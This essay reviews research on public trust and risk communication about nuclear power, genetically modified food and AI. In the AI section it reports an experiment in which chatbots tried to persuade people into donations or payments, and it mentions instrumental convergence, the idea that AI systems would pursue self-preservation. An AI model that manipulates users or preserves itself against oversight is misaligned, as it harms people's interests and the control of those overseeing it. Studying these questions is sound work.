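Slovic and colleagues compare public trust in nuclear power to a client's trust in her accountant. One act of embezzlement is enough to convince her that he can't be trusted, and a hundred honest acts afterwards would do little to restore her confidence. They think two things make the problem worse for nuclear power. An accident shows at once that a technology is dangerous, but showing that it is safe takes many years without one. Reporters also cover nuclear problems anywhere in the world but have nothing to report when a reactor runs normally, so people steadily hear bad news.

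Some of this asymmetry is good reasoning. Suppose a resident thinks the managers of a nearby plant are equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful managers have a serious accident in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%. A year without an accident is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely under careful managers, so it raises her confidence that they are careful only from 50% to 52%. An accident is ten times as likely under careless managers, so it would cut her confidence from 50% to 9%. She would then need 25 consecutive years without an accident to return to 50%. An advertisement should hardly change her confidence, since careless managers would be just as willing to pay for one.

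Nevadans had specific reasons to distrust the Department of Energy. It had let waste leak from its weapons plants for decades, and the clean-up was expected to cost more than $150 billion. The public had also only recently learned that one of the plants released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. People's trust in the department was closely related to how they would have voted on the repository. Among those who doubted that the department would disclose accidents promptly, 85% to 90% would have voted against it, compared with a third of the few who strongly trusted the department to do so. Some people may have distrusted the department because they already opposed its plan. But a task force set up by the Energy Secretary studied the question for two years and concluded that distrust of the department "is not irrational".

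*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes a survey that tested the asymmetry more directly. It gave people 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant and asked how far each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Two later surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) complicated the idea by finding that people's existing trust in an industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. If so, a trusted company may survive a scandal that would ruin a company people already distrusted.

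Slovic (1993) argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that conflicts over risk come from participatory democracy, along with social and technological changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than from public ignorance or irrationality. He and his colleagues had already written that public relations would not create trust, but that strong, competent regulation and more local control over decisions might.

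### Safety publicity before Fukushima

In Japan the publicity worked better and for longer, and its errors did more harm. By 2011 the country had 54 reactors, and safety had become a central theme of official material, including lessons. In 2010 the education ministry and the government's energy agency issued two illustrated readers on nuclear power, one for primary schools and one for junior high schools. The readers told pupils that engineers had designed the plants to withstand large earthquakes and tsunamis. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. The government then withdrew the readers for revision.

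A government published these readers, so public money did not guarantee accuracy. The ministries belonged to a state that was promoting nuclear power, so they had much the same reason as a company to reassure people.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. The commission found that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site. The company put off protective measures, and the regulators let it. The company also resisted new safety rules, partly because they could interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulators were reluctant to write such rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were already safe.

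That last finding suggests how reassurance can make a technology more dangerous. An official who has told the public that a plant can withstand any likely tsunami will find it awkward to demand a higher sea wall, because people will ask why the plant needs one. But the commission was describing regulators, and did not show that regulation was weak because schoolchildren or voters believed what they read. At most, a public that had heard more about the risks might have pressed for better protection.

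The publicity probably made people more favourable to nuclear power, though no survey separates its effect from that of Japan's need for energy. In a 2009 government poll, a majority wanted the country to expand nuclear power, but about half felt uneasy about it. Pupils who believed that the plants could cope with a large tsunami were wrong, and the people who taught them this could have known better. But they were right if they believed that nuclear power was safer than coal, and the accident did not change that. Hannah Ritchie of the research group Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima and more than 2,000 to the strain of the evacuation and its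 aftermath.

A fair lesson could have taught both that nuclear power has a low death rate and that this rate, an average across reactors over decades, doesn't show that a particular plant is safe. Someone who knew only the average would have had no reason to ask whether a coastal plant kept its backup generators in the basement.

### South Korea's citizen deliberation

In 2017 South Korea's government asked a group of citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and promised to respect their answer. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on cancelling the reactors. An independent committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 to represent the country, 471 of whom completed the process. The process resembled a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample before and after its members read briefings, talk in groups and question experts.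 Supporters and opponents of the reactors both contributed to the briefing book and sent speakers to a long final weekend.

At the start, 36.6% of participants wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% wanted to stop. Support for finishing rose by 23 percentage points, far more than any exhibition poll in Japan recorded, but support for stopping also rose by 13. The industry won this vote after answering its critics in front of the people voting, but just over half of the participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government accepted both results, and construction resumed.

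Unlike the pollsters in Tokyo and Nevada, the committee also gave participants a short factual quiz, and their average score roughly doubled. This is the only one of these cases with direct evidence that people became better informed as well as more favourable. It does not prove that the facts changed their votes, because the committee had no comparison group that went without the briefings. The builders had also already spent a great deal of money on the site, which gave even people who would have opposed starting the reactor a good reason to support finishing it.

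The comparison with Nevada also has limits. Koreans were deciding about electricity for their own country, while Nevadans faced storing other states' waste. Koreans could also say no and expect the government to listen, whereas Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain before the industry began explaining to Nevadans why it was safe.

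## Genetically modified food: advertising, information and attitudes

Pollsters in Nevada could only ask people whether the advertisements had changed their minds. The evidence about genetically modified (GM) food is better because researchers have given different groups different information and compared the results. Scientists make a GM crop by altering its genes directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Short texts about GM food did little to improve people's opinion of it or worsened it, but a few weeks of genetics lessons made students like it more.

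### Monsanto's British campaign

In June 1998 the American company Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. One of Monsanto's main products was soya that survives Roundup, its own weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers and processors mixed this soya with the ordinary kind, and British shoppers had been eating both since 1996, unable to tell which foods contained it.

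One advertisement carried the headline that food biotechnology is "a matter of opinions" and that Monsanto believed readers should hear all of them. According to Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*, the company then gave its own opinion, promising more abundant food, cheaper crops and less pesticide use. The campaign also printed Greenpeace's web address. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter-spun*, a newspaper column against GM food, called the debate purposeless because Monsanto would go ahead whatever anyone said.

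That autumn somebody leaked Monsanto's private polling to Greenpeace. Stan Greenberg, who had also polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, found that 51% of the British public considered GM food unacceptable in September 1998. BioWorld gave the October 1997 figure as 38%, while FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gave it as 35%. Campaigners soon treated the advertisements as a cause of the rise. In *Selling a Revolution*, a talk given the following March, Holder (1999) said that the campaign had backfired and badly damaged the company.

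The dates do not support such a firm conclusion. Greenberg's first survey took place eight months before the first advertisement, and opposition was already growing before it appeared. The share of people with negative feelings about the term "genetic modification" rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, before the campaign, and to 50% in September.

A lot of other bad news reached the public that summer. Durant and Lindsey (2000) list the main events in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for Parliament. In June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on GM crops, and in July the government's wildlife agency, English Nature, asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had harmed rats' immune systems. His institute suspended him for publicising the results before other scientists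 had reviewed them. Greenberg polled again in September, without a comparison group of people who had seen the news but not the advertisements.

Greenberg himself blamed mad cow disease. British consumers had heard that the disease could not harm them, then learned in 1996 that infected beef was the likely source of a new fatal human illness. This may explain why people in his focus groups became less supportive when told that British food safety agencies had approved Monsanto's seed, a result that edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* quotes.

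The campaign may have persuaded its intended audience. Monsanto was aiming at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society, and Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the social elite. He could not show that the advertisements caused this either, but the company could have won support among policymakers while failing to persuade the public.

In August 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising regulator, ruled that parts of the campaign had broken its code. Monsanto (1999) apologised and said the regulator had upheld four complaints and rejected nine. FWi's *Monsanto ads make complaints top 10* (2000) puts the number upheld at 81, perhaps because it counts every person who complained. Two of the four complaints concerned advertisements implying that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved Monsanto's GM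 potatoes and tomatoes, when that figure was for all its GM products combined. Monsanto had also claimed 20 years of safety tests but could provide evidence for only 16.

The fourth complaint was about Monsanto quoting academics on whether gene technology is an extension of traditional plant breeding without making it clear that experts disagree. The regulator accepted that the quotations were accurate. But readers who had just been promised every opinion had more reason than usual to assume that the academics spoke for their profession.

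### Which beliefs about GM food can be wrong

Only some objections to GM food rest on factual errors, so a fall in opposition does not always mean that beliefs have become more accurate. The clearest factual question is whether the food is safe to eat. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed a wide range of research in 2016 and found no convincing evidence of harm to health. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues) cites an American poll in which 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public thought GM foods were safe to eat. Regulators still need to check each new product, but the belief that the GM foods now on sale are poisonous is almost certainly mistaken.

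The effects on farming are harder to generalise about. The main worries in *It's hard to swallow* (Arthur, 1998), a newspaper article written soon after the Monsanto campaign, are that farmers will spray more freely, that insects and the birds that eat them will disappear along with the weeds, and that resistance genes will spread to wild plants. These are factual questions too, but the answers depend on the crop and the countryside around it. An American official told British MPs that the two countries' ecologies were very different, so a crop that did little damage in Iowa might do more in Norfolk.

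Questions about ownership are partly factual and partly about values. According to Monbiot, Monsanto had taken 30% of the American soya crop and 15% of the maize crop in only three years, and the European Parliament had accepted patents on genetic material after intense lobbying. A researcher could check the market shares, but experiments can't determine how much of the food supply one company ought to control.

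In 1998, Arthur already considered safety almost settled, and he found it strange that the public worried most about it and less about farming. Americans also seem to worry most about safety. In one of Fernbach and colleagues' surveys, 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for concern. Accurate teaching should therefore reduce opposition somewhat, because so much of it rests on a belief that most scientists reject. But a course that taught only safety would not help pupils judge a dispute over seed patents.

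### Whether trust causes attitudes

Studies of nuclear power found that people who distrust an industry also tend to oppose its plans, but did not establish which comes first. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, tried to find out with an experiment on 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They first measured each person's attitude to genetic modification, then gave people either general, balanced information or information about a particular GM product (a beer or a yoghurt). They attributed the text to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Afterwards, they asked people about the risks and benefits and how far they trusted the source.

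People's attitudes to GM food hardly changed, and the type of information and its supposed source made very little difference. If trust determined attitudes, a text should have persuaded more people when it appeared to come from a source they trusted. Instead, their trust in the source seemed to depend on what they already thought of GM food, as if they had judged the sender's motives by those views.

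This suggests that some of the distrust pollsters find results from opposition. But changing the name on a leaflet is a weak test of trust. Cumbrian sheep farmers judged the nuclear industry by what they knew of its conduct over three decades, and reading an unfamiliar association's text for a few minutes cannot reproduce that experience.

An earlier working paper by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues, apparently on the same experiment, adds that people who received information became less willing to accept GM products. The researchers think the information reminded people of their existing attitudes without changing them. For example, a shopper who vaguely dislikes the idea of GM food may never think about it while choosing a yoghurt until a leaflet on the benefits of GM yoghurt reminds her. Her purchases could then change even though her opinion stayed the same. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer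 Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, also reports that every strategy the researchers tried for communicating benefits had a negative effect on product choice.

Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* reported that Monsanto was acutely aware of a similar danger before its campaign, namely that reassuring advertisements might give people new worries.

### Industry, Greenpeace and independent information

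Most of these studies measured stated opinions, but *The Value of Verifiable Information in a Controversial Market* (Rousu, Huffman and colleagues, 2002) measured how people spent money. In April 2001, the researchers paid 172 adults in two Midwestern cities $40 each to take part in auctions of potatoes, vegetable oil and tortilla chips. Everyone bid on each food twice, once with an ordinary label and once with a label that also mentioned genetic modification.

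The auction rules encouraged people to bid what the food was worth to them. Each person bid in secret, then the organisers ranked the bids and drew a random number, *n*. The *n* − 1 highest bidders bought the food at the *n*th-highest bid. If *n* was five, the top four bidders each paid the fifth-highest bid. People risked overpaying if they bid more than the food was worth to them, and missing a bargain if they bid less.

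Before bidding, people read up to three one-page texts about biotechnology. Leading biotechnology companies, including Monsanto, provided one, and Greenpeace provided another. A group of scientists, religious leaders and other people with no financial stake in the technology approved the third. The results in the table come from *Consumers React to Biotech Food Information*, by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service.

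| Texts read before bidding | Bids for GM-labelled food compared with the same food under a plain label |
|---|---|
| Industry | Slightly higher for two of the three foods |
| Greenpeace | About 35% lower |
| Industry and Greenpeace | 16% to 29% lower |
| Industry and independent | Lower for all three foods |
| Greenpeace and independent | 17% to 22% lower |
| All three | 0% to 11% lower |

The independent text roughly halved the discount among people who had otherwise read only Greenpeace's text, and it removed the small premium among those who had otherwise read only the industry's. Readers might well respond this way to a text that corrects exaggerations on both sides, but bids don't measure the accuracy of their beliefs. A GM potato has no correct price, and a bidder who knew it was safe might still pay less because she disliked Monsanto.

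Negative information seems to have counted for somewhat more than positive information. People who read both the industry and Greenpeace texts bid about 23% less for GM food on average, whereas the midpoint between the results for each text alone was about 17%. The effect was stronger in an earlier auction of irradiated food, where people who read both sides bid as if they had read only the negative one.

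The Economic Research Service concluded that consumers respond to the source of information as well as its content. These auctions cannot separate the two effects, because each source's text was different. Frewer and colleagues did separate them and found that the source's name alone mattered very little, so the independent text may have worked mainly because of its content. The auctions were also small, with about 29 bidders for each combination of texts, and the organisers had telephoned 2,700 homes to get 172 participants.

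### Lessons in the science

McPhetres and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had failed to change attitudes because they had tried to persuade people. They recruited 231 American undergraduates for a five-week online study and randomly assigned them to learn about either genetics or nutrition. The genetics group watched videos and read about DNA and how scientists modify it. The researchers did not tell students whether GM food was safe, and encouraged them to decide for themselves. Both groups answered questions in the first and last weeks and had lessons in the three weeks between. Each session took about 20 minutes.

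| Measure | Genetics group, before and after | Nutrition group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 to 5.06 | 4.52 to 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 to 3.07 | 3.64 to 3.52 |
| Correct answers about GM food, out of 14 | 4.77 to 6.32 | 4.48 to 5.20 |

Among the 160 students whose results the researchers analysed, the average student in the genetics group ended up more favourable to GM food than about two-thirds of the nutrition group, if attitudes followed a bell curve. The effect is much larger than the weak correlation between general science knowledge and support for GM food would suggest, and random assignment gives good reason to think the lessons caused it.

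It is less clear that the students changed their minds because they knew more. The genetics group still got fewer than half the questions right, and its score rose by less than one question more than the nutrition group's. Familiarity with the topic may have contributed, or students may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. A test of how quickly they associated GM food with pleasant words showed no change in either group. Nobody knows how long the new attitudes lasted.

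The lessons' selection of facts may also have favoured GM food. McPhetres and colleagues chose material to help students answer the quiz, which covered the science, methods, regulation and benefits of GM food. One item in the measure of perceived risk asked whether GM foods "have already damaged the environment". A student who became less worried about such damage had not necessarily corrected a mistaken belief.

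McPhetres and colleagues describe their lessons as a model for campaigns to increase acceptance of GM food. They present favourable attitudes as the goal, and their results on attitudes are stronger than their results on accuracy.

### Opponents who think they know most

Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of GM food tended to know less but rate their own understanding more highly. They asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with 15 true-or-false statements, such as that electrons are smaller than atoms. Scores took into account how sure people were of their answers and could range from −45 to 45. The expected score was about 8 points lower for people with the most extreme opposition than for those with none, and the expected rating of their own understanding was about 1.6 points higher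 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers found a similar pattern in further surveys in the United States, France and Germany, although the fall in knowledge was too small to be statistically reliable in the two European samples. They also found the pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change, on which Americans tend to follow their political side.

The finding describes an average, and some strong opponents of GM food are plant scientists. More than 90% of the sample had some objection to it, so the researchers were mostly comparing mild opponents with extreme ones. Only five of the science statements concerned genetics, and an opponent who did badly on statements about electrons might still know a lot about seed patents. Still, the pattern is a serious problem for anyone who measures learning by asking people how much they know, because the most extreme opponents of GM food would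 have seemed the best informed.

Fernbach and colleagues suggest that overconfident people are less open to new information, so teachers may first have to show them the gaps in their knowledge. The experiment by McPhetres and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since students' attitudes improved by about the same amount regardless of their initial views. But this finding came from an exploratory check on a small group of undergraduates, few of whom may have been extreme opponents of genetically modified food.

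### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government held a national debate called GM Nation? before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, there were six regional meetings and several hundred local ones, and people sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* reports an official conclusion that people's attitudes hardened and their concerns grew as they engaged more with the subject.

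The forms cannot support that conclusion, because people with strong views were more likely to attend a meeting. Just over half of participants wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Soon afterwards, the debate's independent evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the population. In that survey, 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that participants in the meetings were more hostile to GM than the public as a whole.

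Ten discussion groups provide better evidence. The organisers excluded anyone who already knew a lot about GM crops or had been active in the controversy, and each group met twice, two weeks apart. By the second meeting, members were more worried about the risks and had become almost completely uncertain about long-term effects on health. They were also more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, and wanted to delay GM crops rather than ban them.

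These people found both warnings and some promises more believable, so they did not simply turn against the technology. We cannot tell whether their beliefs became more accurate, because nobody tested what they knew and there was no comparison group. Doubts about long-term effects were more reasonable in 2003 than they are now, because British shops had been selling GM food for less than a decade. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% of people in the evaluators' survey thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, even though 45% agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers.

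### Why the results differ

The content of the information explains some of the conflict. Monsanto's advertisements and the texts about product benefits gave people a conclusion to accept, while McPhetres and colleagues explained how genetic modification works and let the students draw their own conclusions. Members of the British discussion groups spent two weeks on a controversy in which risks were as prominent as benefits. The students and the discussion groups learned different things, so it makes sense that the students became less worried and the discussion groups more worried.

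Time probably matters too, because a leaflet can remind someone of an opinion in a minute, but an explanation of how a gene gets into a tomato takes longer to follow. Time does not determine which way opinions move, however, since both the students and the British groups had weeks.

People's starting points differed even more. European newspapers had covered GM food heavily before or during the European studies, and Frewer and colleagues warned that their results might not apply where the public had heard little about it. Many Americans had heard very little. Huffman told the Chicago Maroon (*Study shows marketability of genetically modified food*) that people in the auctions who already considered themselves informed responded less to new information.

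The name of the source seems to matter least when it is the only thing researchers change. A sponsor's influence could still be large, because a company that pays for a lesson may also choose its content. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because no experiment has varied source, content, length and prior attitudes together.

### Vermont's labels

A label can give people accurate information about a product without promoting it. On 1 July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to require labels on GM food, with simple wording such as "produced with genetic engineering". A weaker federal law replaced the requirement within weeks, but many of the labels stayed on shelves for months.

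Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States and estimated that compulsory labels had reduced opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont by 19%. Many scientific organisations had opposed such labels, and critics had feared that shoppers would read them as warnings. Lusk had also once expected labels to make people more worried, as he admits in *GMO labels not as bad as I thought*.

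Kolodinsky and Lusk compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere. On a five-point scale, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while in the rest of the country it rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The difference between these changes is 0.28 points. The 19% comes from a larger estimate of 0.59 points, which allows for separate trends in the two places. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels arrived, so the larger estimate partly depends on assuming that the rise would have continued without them, which it might not have.

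| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The effect looks much less certain in the individual surveys. Between March 2014 and March 2017, opposition in Vermont fell by only 0.03 points and concern elsewhere did not change. The estimated effect depends heavily on a peak in Vermont opposition just before the labels appeared and a dip just after. The two samples also answered different questions, one about support for GM food and the other about whether it was a health hazard. If the labels changed how people interpreted only one of these questions, the comparison would be misleading.

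The surveys give some evidence that labels caused no lasting alarm. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control or make them more trusting, but tested neither explanation. Lack of choice had certainly been a grievance in Britain. One food retailer told Monsanto's researchers in 1998 that the company's message to the public had amounted to "Here it is, lump it". Unlike an advertisement about cheaper crops, a label at least addresses that complaint by letting shoppers avoid the product.

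## How knowledge of AI relates to beliefs about its risks

In several studies, the people who knew least about AI were the most eager to use it, and in one of them they were also the most afraid of what it would do to humanity. If knowledge causes these differences, a good course on AI could make people less afraid of it but also less eager to use it.

### Keener to use AI and more afraid of it

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In four polls reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% to 74% of respondents predicted this. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

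The researchers then ran seven studies and mostly found the opposite. In six of them, they tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions and compared the scores with people's willingness to use it. Studies 2 and 3 in the table measured willingness on five-point scales, and Studies 4 to 7 used seven-point scales.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness to use AI | Difference for someone with four more right answers |
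|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement that AI makes life easier, has more benefits than drawbacks and so on | No test; 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the AI expertise |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments | 0.2 lower |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 0.4 lower |
| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | 0.4 lower |
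| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The same statements as in Study 1 | 0.2 lower |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | 0.2 lower |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks | 0.5 lower or 0.3 higher, depending on the tasks |

The differences are small, but they recur. The comparison of countries is the weakest evidence, because it measures expertise by such things as AI job titles and coursework, which reflect how many specialists a country has rather than what ordinary citizens know. Countries with many specialists also tend to be rich, and the gap shrinks to about 4 points after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. The findings on undergraduates raise a different doubt, since a student who won't let a chatbot write her essay may simply think it is cheating.

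Study 5 is the most useful here because it also measured beliefs about AI. People who answered four more questions correctly rated AI about 0.3 points more capable on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.4 points less afraid that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete or take away their humanity. In a follow-up to Study 6, people who knew less about AI also considered it less ethical to use for the 26 tasks, even though they wanted it to do more.

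In the same researchers' own studies, better-informed consumers rated AI as more ethical, and in Study 5 as more capable. Yet *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, their article for marketers, says that better-informed consumers focus on AI's "technical limitations and ethical concerns".

### AI as magic

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. For example, someone who hears that AI can predict whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows that the program found patterns in many jokes will be less impressed. In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for some of their greater willingness to use AI.

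To test this idea, Study 7 had one group of participants consider tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and another group consider matching tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's facts and sources. If people are drawn to AI because it seems magical, that attraction should appear only in the first group. People with lower scores were keener to give AI tasks like the opinion piece, but the pattern reversed for tasks like fact-checking.

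A simpler explanation for the reversal is that knowledge makes people more selective about which tasks they prefer AI for. Preference for AI differed between the two kinds of task by about 1.7 points among people who scored one standard deviation above average, but by only about 0.6 among those who scored one standard deviation below. The less informed may have been more open to AI writing an opinion piece because they saw less difference between the tasks. Both explanations could be partly right. But as Tully and colleagues acknowledge, they measured what people already knew and did not try to teach them, so neither explanation shows that lessons would change anyone's mind.

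The finding about use may also be narrower than it looks. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed Study 3, which asked which AI tools people had used, not which they would like to use. For image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, the odds of having used a tool fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra knowledge. The link was weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and its statistical reliability depended on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. People who knew less had tried a wider range of AI products, but they had not clearly used writing assistants more.

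Careless answering could produce some of that pattern. For each of the four less common kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it. A person who clicks through the survey without reading it will do badly on the knowledge test and will seem to have used tools they haven't. Tully and colleagues turned away people who failed an attention check at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

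### Why use, fear and judgement need separate questions

A nurse might use a chatbot every day and still think that its developers are risking disaster. Her brother might think the warnings are exaggerated but never use a chatbot because he enjoys writing his own letters. A survey that combined use and worry into one "attitude to AI" score could rate them the same.

Developers earn money from people who are willing to use AI, while voters who fear it may ask for regulation. If better-informed people are less willing to use AI but also less afraid of it, knowledge hurts developers' sales but increases political goodwill towards them, and no single measure of favourability would capture both effects.

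Fear is a poor guide to how people judge a risk. Participants in Study 5 rated statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans". Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of this may be more afraid than someone who thinks there is a 40% chance. The study did not measure how likely participants thought it was, or whether they could tell true claims about danger from false ones. The lower fear among better-informed participants might therefore reflect more accurate beliefs or just familiarity.

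### What surveys find about knowledge and perceived risk

Surveys that ask directly about risk differ on whether people who know more about AI see more or less of it. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 people in a representative Dutch panel. People more familiar with technologies such as deepfakes and chatbots expected automated decisions in healthcare to be more helpful, but also slightly riskier. Those who asked chatbots about their health saw less risk. People who rated their own AI literacy highly saw neither more nor less risk than others.

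All of these links were weak. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, familiarity had a correlation of 0.18 with perceived helpfulness and 0.07 with perceived risk, and chatbot use had a correlation of −0.11 with perceived risk. But because the two correlations with risk had opposite signs, a pollster who asked only about familiarity would have concluded that knowledge makes people warier, and one who asked only about chatbot use would have concluded that it makes them less wary.

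Technical training also has a mixed relationship with perceived risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them in computing or data science, how concerned they were about 12 named risks. They also described ten uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without naming the risks. Students who specialised in AI were more concerned about the named risks, but they saw less risk in the uses and were more willing to adopt them.

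Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", assuming that the other students were closer to the truth. But the study included only 23 students from other fields, and no one has established how risky a job-ranking platform is. Still, a student can evidently worry about "bias" when it appears on a list and worry much less about a product that might be biased. A course that tests pupils only with such a list would not detect this difference.

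Other findings conflict too. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Said and colleagues as showing that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. But the survey of ChatGPT users' knowledge that Li and colleagues cite found that people who knew more saw greater risks.

"Knowledge of AI" covers subjects that have little to do with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. This idea is one of the main arguments for expecting catastrophe. An engineer can therefore know a lot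 about training models without having considered why some of her colleagues fear them, though she might reject the argument if she heard it.

### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Researchers also disagree because some test people's knowledge and others ask people to rate their own. Tully and colleagues asked questions with right answers. Westerbeek and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that they could tell when AI was personalising what a website showed them. A confident person may agree with that and be wrong, just as the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food tended to overestimate how well they understood it.

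Self-rated and tested knowledge can move in opposite directions. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave some people an interactive tutorial on language models. Their average self-rated AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, but their performance on questions about the topic fell slightly. A sponsor who relied on self-reported learning would have considered the tutorial a success.

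Tested knowledge is the better measure, but the tests are often very short. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge with two questions in an experiment with 500 Americans. Among those who had seen only a standard disclaimer, people with the lowest scores trusted chatbots most for health information and felt surest about when to rely on them. This agrees with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are keener on it, though two questions can only roughly distinguish how much people know.

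### Lessons in how AI works

Experiments give better evidence of the effects of teaching because researchers decide who learns what. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, an online tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a sentence, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable answers by picking the one that earns the higher reward. Some examples show how a model can persuade people by appealing to their emotions or tailoring a message to them.

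The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either the tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to get a donation for Save the Children, extract money for no particular cause, or steer them towards a featured hotel. The tutorial group rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

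The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which many people would be glad to have agreed to. Being harder to persuade therefore does not by itself show better judgement. Those in the tutorial group who did pay may have been more discerning. On average, they gave the charity more than those who paid in the video group ($71.81 against $62.54) and gave the chatbot with no cause less ($43.18 against $60.82), but these averages come from few people.

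Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after the tutorial, in which participants practised the steps by which a model learns, and by almost as much after the video, a short history lesson. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. However, every participant had one of the two lessons, so the fall may be partly due to people answering the same question twice.

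Zhao and colleagues taught something closer to critical literacy. They used four tutorials from a Google website, on fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, and language models. About 600 people either worked through an interactive version, read the same material as a plain document, or received no lesson. All of them then had to identify the problem and choose a remedy in realistic cases, including one modelled on an Amazon recruiting tool that had marked down female applicants.

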